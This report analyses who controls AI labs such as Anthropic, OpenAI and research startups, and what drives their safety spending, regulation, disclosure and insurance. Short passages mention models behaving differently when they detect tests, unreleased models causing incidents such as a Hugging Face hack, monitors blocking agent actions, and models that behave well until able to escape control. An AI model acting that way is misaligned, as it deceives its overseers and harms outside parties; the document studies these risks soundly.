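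| Refusing to fund the next round | No | OpenAI lowered its fundraising target in autumn 2026 |
| Selling shares or criticising in public | No | Analysts question managers about a delayed model |

Shareholders vote mainly to elect directors, who can replace the chief executive. The other directors can outvote an investor who holds a board seat. An investor with a veto can block certain decisions, such as a sale or the creation of new shares, but can't use it to force the company to act.

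*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that Anthropic's charter once required some decisions to be approved by either the investors' director or 61 percent of the board. On a board of seven, 61 percent means five directors, so the investors' director could have blocked such a decision even if four others supported it. The list of these decisions was secret. Anthropic later dropped the rule from its charter, although the investors may have kept similar rights in an unpublished contract.

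An investor needs no contractual right to refuse to invest, and when a company is short of money, refusing can achieve more than a vote. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, needed capital in 2025. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), MPower's board approved a deal that would raise two existing lenders' combined stake from 25 percent to nearly 85 percent.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

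Anthropic has split economic ownership from control more thoroughly than most companies. Anthropic set out five classes of shares in its October 2026 filing.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
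| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

#### The trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and can elect and remove four of its seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, though the founders helped select the first trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust, present it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a way to help AI develop safely.

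In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four became known for work on AI safety, and judging whether a model is dangerous takes technical knowledge.

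The trustees can't order Anthropic to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the IPO filing excludes daily management and strategy from their authority. They can advise, and replace directors who ignore them. The new directors could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic must also notify the trust before some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

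An empty board seat weakens this power. In early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have decided the matter if the two groups had opposed each other over a release.

#### The founders

The founders decide most other votes through their Class F share, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Before the IPO, holders of preferred stock elected one of those three, so outside investors lost some formal power over the board when Anthropic went public.

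**Example: how many votes the founders have**

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has about 17.4 billion shares. Roughly a third are non-voting shares held by Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund, which leaves about 11.7 billion Class A shares. The founders together own 1.68 billion of these, or 14 percent, which carry about 7 percent of the general vote. With the Class F share, the founders have about 57 percent of the vote.

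They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. If they did, they would own less than 2 percent of the company but still hold more than 51 percent of the vote.

#### When each power ends

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. This makes a quick takeover of the board difficult. Public shareholders would still elect only a minority of directors, because the trust's share has no end date.

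The trust's powers can still change. Under the charter in force before the IPO, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The trust's founding agreement was still unpublished in early October, and loops suspected it contained another way to dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the full filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust is therefore a strong check on investors but a weaker one on founders who have the employees' support.

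#### What public shareholders can do

Anthropic told buyers of its Class A shares that they generally couldn't affect the outcome of a vote. The one exception is when most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share. Its votes are then split in the same proportion as those of the Class A shareholders, who therefore decide the matter.

Shareholders can also pressure managers without winning a vote. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted difficult calls with analysts if a rival released a stronger model and Anthropic looked too slow. Shareholders who lose patience can sell their shares.

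### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic gives the decision whether to deploy an AI system as an example of where the freedom to weigh these interests matters.

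The first Delaware ruling on these duties came in July 2026, in a case where shareholders argued that the directors should have looked harder for a better price in the MPower deal. The court dismissed the case because MPower's directors, unlike those of an ordinary company selling control, didn't have to get the highest value for shareholders. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, explain that the law protects a director's balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested and not completely irrational. They work for Wilson Sonsini, which advised Anthropic on its trust and its IPO, but Wachtell Lipton reads the ruling the same way.

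A board that held back a profitable model for safety reasons would probably have strong legal protection, but the same rule would also protect a board that considered the dangers and released the model anyway.

**Example: who can take the directors to court**

The Delaware Code section *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) lets only shareholders sue over the balancing duty. In a private company they need 2 percent of the shares, which would have cost $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. In a listed company they need only $2 million worth, or about 22,500 shares at $88.91 each.

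Going public therefore let many more people bring such a lawsuit, including a safety group with a wealthy donor. Someone harmed by a model couldn't use this law without buying shares, although other laws might help them. Anthropic says it added the trust partly because public benefit status alone leaves directors directly accountable only to shareholders.

A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. CNBC reported that xAI, which had registered as one in Nevada, did so in 2024.

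### OpenAI's board and its funders

#### The five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, the largest of them, had no board seat. But Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

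Pressure from staff did much to reverse the decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

Other investors also pressed for Altman's return, but Microsoft's job offer was probably the investors' most effective move because it made the staff's threat to leave believable. The directors could legally have refused, but they might then have controlled a company with almost no employees.

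This doesn't show that a board would lose a dispute over a dangerous model. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The directors also gave staff little explanation. If they had published evidence that a model was unsafe, more employees might have supported them.

#### SoftBank's condition and the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's early investors bought rights to a limited share of its profits, but later investors wanted ordinary shares with no such limit. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

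OpenAI first proposed a structure that would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants, with little control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can challenge how a charity uses its assets, examined the plan. In May 2025, after discussions with them, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control.

OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalisation gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation and Microsoft about 27 percent. Staff and other investors got the rest. Although Microsoft's stake was slightly larger, only the foundation can appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

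Investors got shares without a profit limit, and the attorneys general preserved the foundation's control. SoftBank's deadline probably made OpenAI hurry, but OpenAI already wanted to restructure to raise more money. The attorneys general, who had invested nothing, had more influence over who controls the company than SoftBank, which had $20 billion at stake.

The foundation isn't fully independent of the business. Many of its directors also sit on the commercial board, and its own wealth depends on OpenAI's value. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and can attend the commercial board's meetings but not vote.

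### Founder control at the research startups

Research startups publish much less about their governance, but several of their founders appear to have even more control than Anthropic's founders do. The Information reported in 2025 that Mira Murati's vote on the Thinking Machines board outweighed all the other directors' votes combined. Thinking Machines' founders also held shares with 100 times the usual votes and had authorized Murati to cast those votes.

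Those votes let Murati replace her chief technology officer in January 2026, but she couldn't stop his colleagues from leaving or investors from walking away. She has more formal power than Dario Amodei, because he shares a vote with six co-founders and the trust chose most of the directors on his board. In practice she may have less freedom, because Thinking Machines needs new money much sooner.

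Ilya Sutskever turned down Meta's offer to buy Safe Superintelligence and has resisted reported investor pressure to launch a model. Liang Wenfeng has kept control of DeepSeek. No startup in FutureSearch's comparison has publicly described a body that could overrule its founder on safety, like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation.

### Protection for safety, or for founders?

Insulating decision-makers from investors helps safety if they are more careful than the investors would be. There is some reason to expect this when a delay is expensive, because shareholders lose money as soon as a release slips, while much of the damage from an unsafe model would fall on people who own no shares.

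Investors can also be a useful check. They may worry about lawsuits, lost customers and fraud, and a fund that owns shares across the economy would lose money if an AI model helped someone attack banks or power grids. Founders may be less cautious if they believe the world is safer when their own lab leads.

Most insulated companies have nothing to do with AI safety. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while shares in technology companies with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The figures don't show whether founder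 control helped, because companies that investors badly want to own can also demand it.

Companies that let a guardian of their mission override investors are much rarer. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard described in Fortune (2026), counts only three. One is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing the brand's chief executive for supporting its political activism. The others are OpenAI, which had a crisis in 2023, and Anthropic. Three cases are too few to predict much, but they suggest that such arrangements are hard to maintain when the guardians and investors want different things.

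Outsiders also can't easily tell whether insulated managers are being careful, and trustees or shareholders can't act on a failure they haven't been told about. Gadinis (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test*, praises Anthropic's published rules but considers its monitoring weak. Anthropic has warned investors that its models behave differently when they detect a test, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment.

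Anthropic has at least given some of its investors' power to a body with no money at stake. The startups have mostly just taken power away from investors and left founders in control, which protects safety only as far as the founder wants it to. An investor who disagrees can do little except stop funding the company.

### Holding back a finished model

These arrangements may soon face a test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources in reporting that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

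#### Who could decide

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the release decision | Executives; the filing doesn't clearly say when the board must decide | Altman or someone he designates, after advice from an internal safety group |
| Who could stop a release | A majority of the board | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Who can replace the directors | The trust for four, normally the founders for three | The foundation for all of them |

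OpenAI has a clearer rule than Anthropic on who can stop a release. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. In no widely reported case has the committee stopped a release that Altman wanted. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of two directors, but Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement to leave release decisions to the board.

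Anthropic's trustees are more independent than OpenAI's overlapping boards, but they would need more steps to stop a release. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, perhaps within days. If the founders wanted to hold the model back, the process would be much simpler, and no investor could outvote them.

#### Who would bear the cost

**Example: a three-month delay at Anthropic**

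Suppose a delay keeps Anthropic's quarterly revenue at $17 billion instead of growing 20 percent to $20.4 billion. The company loses $3.4 billion in sales but saves about 16 cents of each lost dollar on compute to serve customers, so its operating result is about $2.9 billion worse.

If the news also lowered Anthropic's share price by 10 percent from $88.91, the trustees would lose nothing. Amazon would lose about $23 billion on paper, Google about $21 billion and the seven founders about $15 billion together.

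Amazon and Google would therefore lose the most from the delay, but neither has a general vote. As suppliers, they could still put pressure on Anthropic, and Google could withhold money if the delay caused Anthropic to miss its revenue targets. Anthropic has enough cash to get through a short delay without either of them.

Anthropic's founders told investors that they had held back their most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Gadinis gives the limited release of Mythos in spring 2026 as an example. That decision didn't drive investors away, since Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May. But sales of its other products were growing very quickly at the time, and a delay would be a harder test if Anthropic had nothing else new to sell.

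A long delay would be harder for OpenAI, because it still depends on private investors to cover its losses. A weaker product could also delay its IPO, and with it Amazon's conditional investment. Altman would know what money a late release might put at risk even if nobody at Amazon mentioned the model. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

The employees' position is harder to predict. In 2023 OpenAI's staff, investors and chief executive wanted the same thing. In a dispute over an unsafe model, staff might threaten to leave unless the company held it back, but their shares would be worth more if the company released it.

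#### Models that never reach customers

Some insiders want labs to keep their strongest models in-house and sell only products built with the models' help. Customers would lose direct access, but the labs could still use the models for their own research and earn some money from them. Investors might accept this much more readily than a halt to training.

It would also leave much of the risk in place. Mills reports that unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. A committee with power over releases can't help much if a lab never plans to release the model. Someone also has to be able to stop the lab from training or using the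 model internally, and neither company has publicly given an outside body a clear right to do that.

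## What makes a funded lab spend on safety

A board can hold back a dangerous model only if someone has found the danger. Finding it takes researchers and compute that the lab could use for its next product. Investors' support for this work depends partly on who would pay for the failures it prevents.

Many failures cost a lab's customers money. If a travel agency's chatbot misleads people about cancelling a booking, the agency may have to compensate them and may switch to another model. A catastrophe, such as a model helping someone shut down a power grid, would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the lab. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls the first kind of failure a product accident and the second a non-product accident, and expects market pressure to work much better on product accidents.

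### Failures that cost customers money

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells several competing companies access to its AI. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each company then negotiates a fee, decides how much safety training to add for its own product, and competes with the others for consumers.

In the main version of the model, only the companies using the AI lose money when it misbehaves, through fines or damage to their reputation. The provider gains from safety because it can charge more for a safer model. A company's costs fall as its model receives more safety training:

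cost per unit sold = a + b ÷ (effective safety data)^β

effective safety data = company's own examples + (provider's examples)^ρ

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b reflects how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly training prevents them. If β is 0.5, a company needs four times as much effective data to halve its accident costs. The value of ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples fit each company's work less well than the company's own.

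Competition makes companies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from rivals. A model provider may spend too little, because it pays for all of its safety training but receives only part of the benefit.

**Example: a provider that stops too early**

Suppose a provider has ten business customers, and each wants the equivalent of 400 safety examples of its own. An example costs a customer $50 and the provider $1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples replace 100 of each customer's. The provider recovers half of its customers' savings through higher fees.

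The provider earns most by making 15,625 examples, which replace 125 for each customer. The combined earnings of the provider and its customers would be highest if it made 62,500, which replace 250 for each customer. Together they spend about $153,000 on safety in the first case and $137,500 in the second.

The products are equally safe in both cases, because the customers make up the difference at a higher price. If the customers do no safety training of their own, the products are less safe when the provider spends too little. The customers would gain by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately and has little reason to pay for a benefit that its rivals also receive.

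In Tsoy's model, the provider also spends more on safety when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by use. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage-based fees, so its pricing is closer to the case where the provider spends less. But Anthropic could lose customers to a rival with a safer AI model, which probably gives it a reason to invest in safety that Tsoy's single provider lacks.

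A legal minimum for safety never reduces safety spending in this model, though a very strict one could make companies stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents and subsidies for safety training can also raise spending. Making the provider liable for accidents gives results similar to those of the model's main version.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers errors such as toxic language and bad advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data, and its main measure of welfare omits the direct harm accidents do to consumers. The model therefore gives some reason to expect labs to make useful, well-behaved products, but none to expect them to prevent a disaster.

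### Losses larger than the investors' stake

Under limited liability, shareholders don't have to pay their company's debts. An investor who puts $1 billion into a startup can lose at most that $1 billion, whether the startup's model causes $10 billion of damage or $200 billion. She therefore has little financial reason to pay for preventing damage beyond her stake.

**Example: a safety measure that shareholders would reject**

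Suppose a startup worth $5 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $200 million safety measure would remove the risk. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society gains far more from the measure than it costs. But the shareholders can lose at most $5 billion, so the measure saves them only $50 million on average, which is $150 million less than its cost.

If the same risk came from a company worth $1.5 trillion, and courts made it pay for all the damage, its shareholders would want the safety measure. Limited liability therefore weakens a research startup's incentive to spend on safety more than a large lab's.

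Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay the damages a court might award. Trout asked which AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company. Based on their 2025 finances, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could easily have paid. Most AI startups couldn't, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have depended on investors' willingness to rescue them.

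Anthropic could now pay the $20 billion. Even before its IPO, it had more than seven times that amount in cash, investments and credit. OpenAI could probably pay too, but it might need to raise more money during a crisis. Safe Superintelligence has raised only about $8 billion in total, so it would still fail the test.

A lab that can afford safety work still has other reasons to neglect it. Trout points out that a lab pays for its own safety research while rivals can copy the results, and that it may lose market share if it is delayed. A serious accident at one lab could also damage the whole industry, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged the nuclear industry, and the lab that caused it would bear only part of that loss.

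### How much labs spend on safety

The clearest public figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Safety work used an estimated 6 percent of AI research compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems themselves used about 12 percent.

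**Example: the safety share in dollars**

Anthropic spent an estimated $7.2 billion on compute for research and internal use in the third quarter. If 6 percent of that went to safety, it would come to about $430 million, or $1.7 billion a year. That annual figure is more than AMI Labs has raised, so even a small safety share at a large lab can cost more than a startup's entire operations.

The 6 percent figure doesn't measure Anthropic's total effort on safety. The company said safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Some of the work depends more on people. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Another system checks the agents' actions before they happen and blocked about one in 47,000 in August.

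OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute. In July 2023 it pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling AI that is smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible for this work in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would quickly have become a smaller share of the company's total. If a lab's compute triples each year, it has 27 times as much after three years, and one-fifth of the original amount is about 0.7 percent of the new total.

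#### What remains undisclosed

Anthropic has published one week of data and no full safety budget. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta don't appear to have published a comparable figure. Investors can't work out safety spending from company accounts either, because it is normally included in research costs. Epoch AI separates AI companies' spending into compute, staff and other costs, with no category for safety.

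Publication counts are a poor substitute for figures on safety spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify research titles from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It warns against comparing the three labs directly, because Google DeepMind's list includes papers in general, while the other two choose which work to feature on their websites. A lab can also do safety work that it never publishes.

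A better method would start by tracking how companies use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every computing job, with its purpose, user, model and chip-hours, and publish the totals. They think a company under pressure could cheat a basic version, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, the possible error is larger than Anthropic's whole safety share. The method would then be more useful for checking a large cut in capability research than a modest rise in safety spending. Auditors would also have to decide how to classify work that serves both safety and capabilities.

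### Where more safety compute could come from

A lab that wants more compute for safety has to take it from customers or from capability research, unless it buys more chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources. It assumes an 18-month period and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's analysis of racing labs. A regulator tries to reduce the danger while limiting how much customers lose.

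The lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. Half of its safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from sources such as watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

speed of safety learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5 percent)

**Example: customers give up a fifth of their compute**

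If the customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, the safety share can rise from 5 to about 14.8 percent. Safety learning becomes about 36 percent faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Customers lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value they get from it, because Gan assumes that they give up their least valuable uses first.

Spending more of the safety compute early lowers the chance further, to about 51 percent, because the knowledge gained protects against everything that follows. If the starting chance is 25 percent, it falls to about 14 percent.

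Taking compute from research instead gives safety work more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's main scenario, a lab loses less by taking the compute from customers. The reverse is true when research uses more than about 64 percent of all compute, because losing one percentage point then slows research less.

Anthropic seems to be above that level, because serving customers took only 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. But the rest includes serving free users and some safety work, so capability research could still be below 64 percent. Gan cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI put about half of its compute into research in 2025, which would make customers the better source at OpenAI.

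Investors might prefer that Anthropic take compute from research rather than from paying customers. Cutting the customers' share by ten percentage points would remove more than a third of the capacity that earns money. The same cut to research wouldn't reduce sales at first, though it could weaken the next model.

Gan's exact threshold depends on uncertain assumptions, especially how quickly extra AI services lose value to customers. He also assumes that a regulator can enforce the division. The White House Accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety compute, so labs can choose how much to use.

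### Safety practice at large labs and startups

Several large labs publish safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they plan to use. They also publish model reports, often called system cards, with test results for new releases. Anthropic goes further by publishing company-wide risk reports, which cover its internal use of its models as well as the products it sells.

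Outsiders have found mistakes in these reports. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work.

Anthropic has since corrected the February report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and the access stayed open for several weeks.

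More research compute probably wouldn't have prevented either failure. Preventing them would have taken careful management of contractors and access, which a measure of safety compute doesn't include.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information it didn't have to disclose. A lab that publishes its failures can look worse than one that publishes nothing, so investors and journalists should be careful about comparing labs by the number of known incidents.

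Research startups offer outsiders less to examine, and several have released no model. Thinking Machines, which released Inkling, and Reflection, which released Beam 1.0, don't appear to have published company-wide risk reports like Anthropic's.

Testing before release is especially important for these two models because their weights are public. Anthropic can add a filter to Claude or switch it off, as it did in June 2026. Thinking Machines and Reflection can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and users can remove a model's safeguards with further training. Thinking Machines can watch for this on Tinker, its training service, but not on a customer's computers.

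The models are less dangerous because they are less capable, and a criminal could already download stronger Chinese ones. But a general capability index may miss a specific dangerous skill. Government tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 show that outsiders can examine an open-weight model in detail, and they could test a startup's model the same way before its release.

### When the law counts revenue

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The heaviest duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

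| Duty under SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Only those above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information about each new frontier model | Yes | |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | | Yes |

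A startup with billions of dollars and few sales can therefore avoid the most important duties. Safe Superintelligence has no product to sell. Its $8 billion would pay for more than 30 runs of 10^26 calculations, at the $225 million per run estimated earlier. If it trained a very capable model and used it only for its own research, it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or send the state an assessment of the risks. Thinking Machines' estimated revenue is also below the limit.

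**Example: does Inkling count as a frontier model?**

A common estimate of the calculations in a training run is six times the model's active parameters times the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, it reads. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, so it would need about 407 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 calculations. Developers of similar models have typically used tens of trillions. Unless Thinking Machines did an unusually large amount of later training, Inkling probably falls outside the law altogether.

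The revenue test is meant to spare small companies the cost of compliance, which is reasonable, but revenue is a poor measure of what these startups can afford. A startup that can afford to rent as much computing power as Reflection does could surely pay someone to write a safety framework.

Lawmakers could count spending on compute instead. New York's legislature did this in a 2025 bill covering developers with more than $100 million in training costs, though the state later moved to a revenue test like California's. The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test for its rules on the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Inkling would reach that threshold with about 41 trillion training tokens.

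Large labs may not fear SB 53 much either. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The law probably does more good by making labs publish plans that employees, customers and journalists can compare with what the labs do.

### Disclosure to investors

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that standard disclosures about AI risk would help investors direct money to more careful companies. They value an uncertain investment with a simple formula:

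risk-adjusted value = expected return − (risk aversion × standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how widely the possible returns vary.

**Example: a disclosure that stops an investment**

Suppose an investor expects to gain $3 billion, with a standard deviation of $4 billion. Her risk aversion is 0.5, so she subtracts half the standard deviation from the expected gain, and the investment is worth $1 billion to her (3 − 0.5 × 4). A safety report then shows that the company could face large lawsuits. If this raises the standard deviation to $6 billion, the risk-adjusted value falls to zero, even if she doesn't lower her expected gain.

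The formula also shows why disclosure does less to prevent catastrophes. The expected return is the investor's own, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, so harm to strangers affects it only if the company has to pay. They add that investors care less about risk when excitement about AI is high.

Anthropic's IPO supports this doubt, because investors ordered far more shares than the company offered despite its warnings about testing and monitoring. They may have thought the danger was small or that other people would bear most of it.

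Disclosure would still help investors who already want to fund safer companies, as well as regulators and insurers. It works best if every developer has to answer the same questions, because otherwise the most open company may scare away investors while its rivals stay quiet.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

A no-fault liability law could make labs pay for more of the harm they cause, because victims wouldn't have to prove that a lab had been careless. But victims would still have to show which model caused the damage, and a bankrupt startup couldn't pay them in full. The threat of a lawsuit is also weak if a founder or investor thinks the startup will be worth nothing unless it takes the risk.

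Compulsory insurance would help with the bankruptcy problem by making developers arrange money for damages in advance. It could also prevent some accidents, because an insurer can charge careful developers less, inspect developers' work and refuse to cover those that ignore its conditions.

**Example: a premium that rewards testing**

Suppose an insurer thinks a lab has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss. The basic premium is $100 million a year, before the insurer's costs and profit. If better testing halves the risk, the premium falls by $50 million a year, so the lab has a reason to spend up to that much on testing each year.

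Ordinary business insurance alone won't make a lab spend on safety. Trout expects existing policies to cover most everyday AI failures but to exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout therefore proposes requiring labs to insure only against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that covers the few leading developers. A lab could not meet the requirement with an insurance company that it owned and that covered nobody else.

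Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. The labs would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to care about the others' safety. This might work where voluntary cooperation has been weak, though labs would probably be reluctant to show rivals their unreleased models.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Whether it reduces harm overall depends on how well the insurer can judge a lab's work, and there has been no AI catastrophe from which to calculate a premium. Tomei and colleagues add that many businesses use the same few models, so one fault could cause losses at many of them. Insurers normally rely on customers having separate accidents, but here they could face all the claims at once.

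The $20 billion limit is also low compared with the damage that worries many researchers, and no commercial insurer can cover human extinction. Trout replies that work to prevent smaller disasters should also prevent some larger ones. That seems plausible for security and monitoring, but less so for the risk that a model behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though the company didn't fund the research.

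Compulsory insurance would burden startups most. A $100 million premium is less than a day's revenue for Anthropic but a tenth of everything AMI has raised. The premium should be lower for less capable models, or the rule would protect the large labs from competitors that add little danger.

### Investors who care about safety

Investors who personally care about safety might fund unprofitable precautions. Anthropic is the best test. After Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, disagreements over the company's direction led Anthropic's founders to leave, according to reporting quoted by Contrary Research. Some at OpenAI had feared that industry would gain control of the organisation.

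Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large round in 2021. The company raised $124 million at a pre-money valuation of $550 million, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another donor to AI safety, led a $580 million round in 2022.

This money let Anthropic's founders set up a company with unusual safety rules before they needed much from ordinary investors. But the two rounds raised $704 million, less than 0.5% of what the company raised in 2026. As a lab grows, it needs far more money than investors who put safety first can supply.

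Rules such as Anthropic's trust also last longer than a particular shareholder's good intentions, because shares can pass to an owner who may be less careful. After FTX collapsed and Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud, some of FTX's Anthropic shares ended up with Abu Dhabi.

Critics make the more serious charge that money from safety-minded funders created another competitor and sped up the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic's very good models are "not entirely a good thing". He also thinks its safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate.

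The early investors can answer that a race would have happened anyway. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed public competition by a few months, but couldn't prevent it.

The charge still looks at least partly right for later years. As a third strong lab, Anthropic has given OpenAI and Google more reason to hurry, and it has helped show investors how much money coding agents can make. But it has also published more about its own risks than it had to and has called for a coordinated slowdown. Nobody can measure whether these benefits outweigh the extra speed, because we can't observe what the other labs would have done without Anthropic.

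Safety-minded investors may have more influence through how they use their profits. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away were worth about $120 billion just after the IPO. A small part of that could pay for a lot of independent safety research. But the founders haven't promised all of it to safety, and organisations that expect the money would have a reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise.

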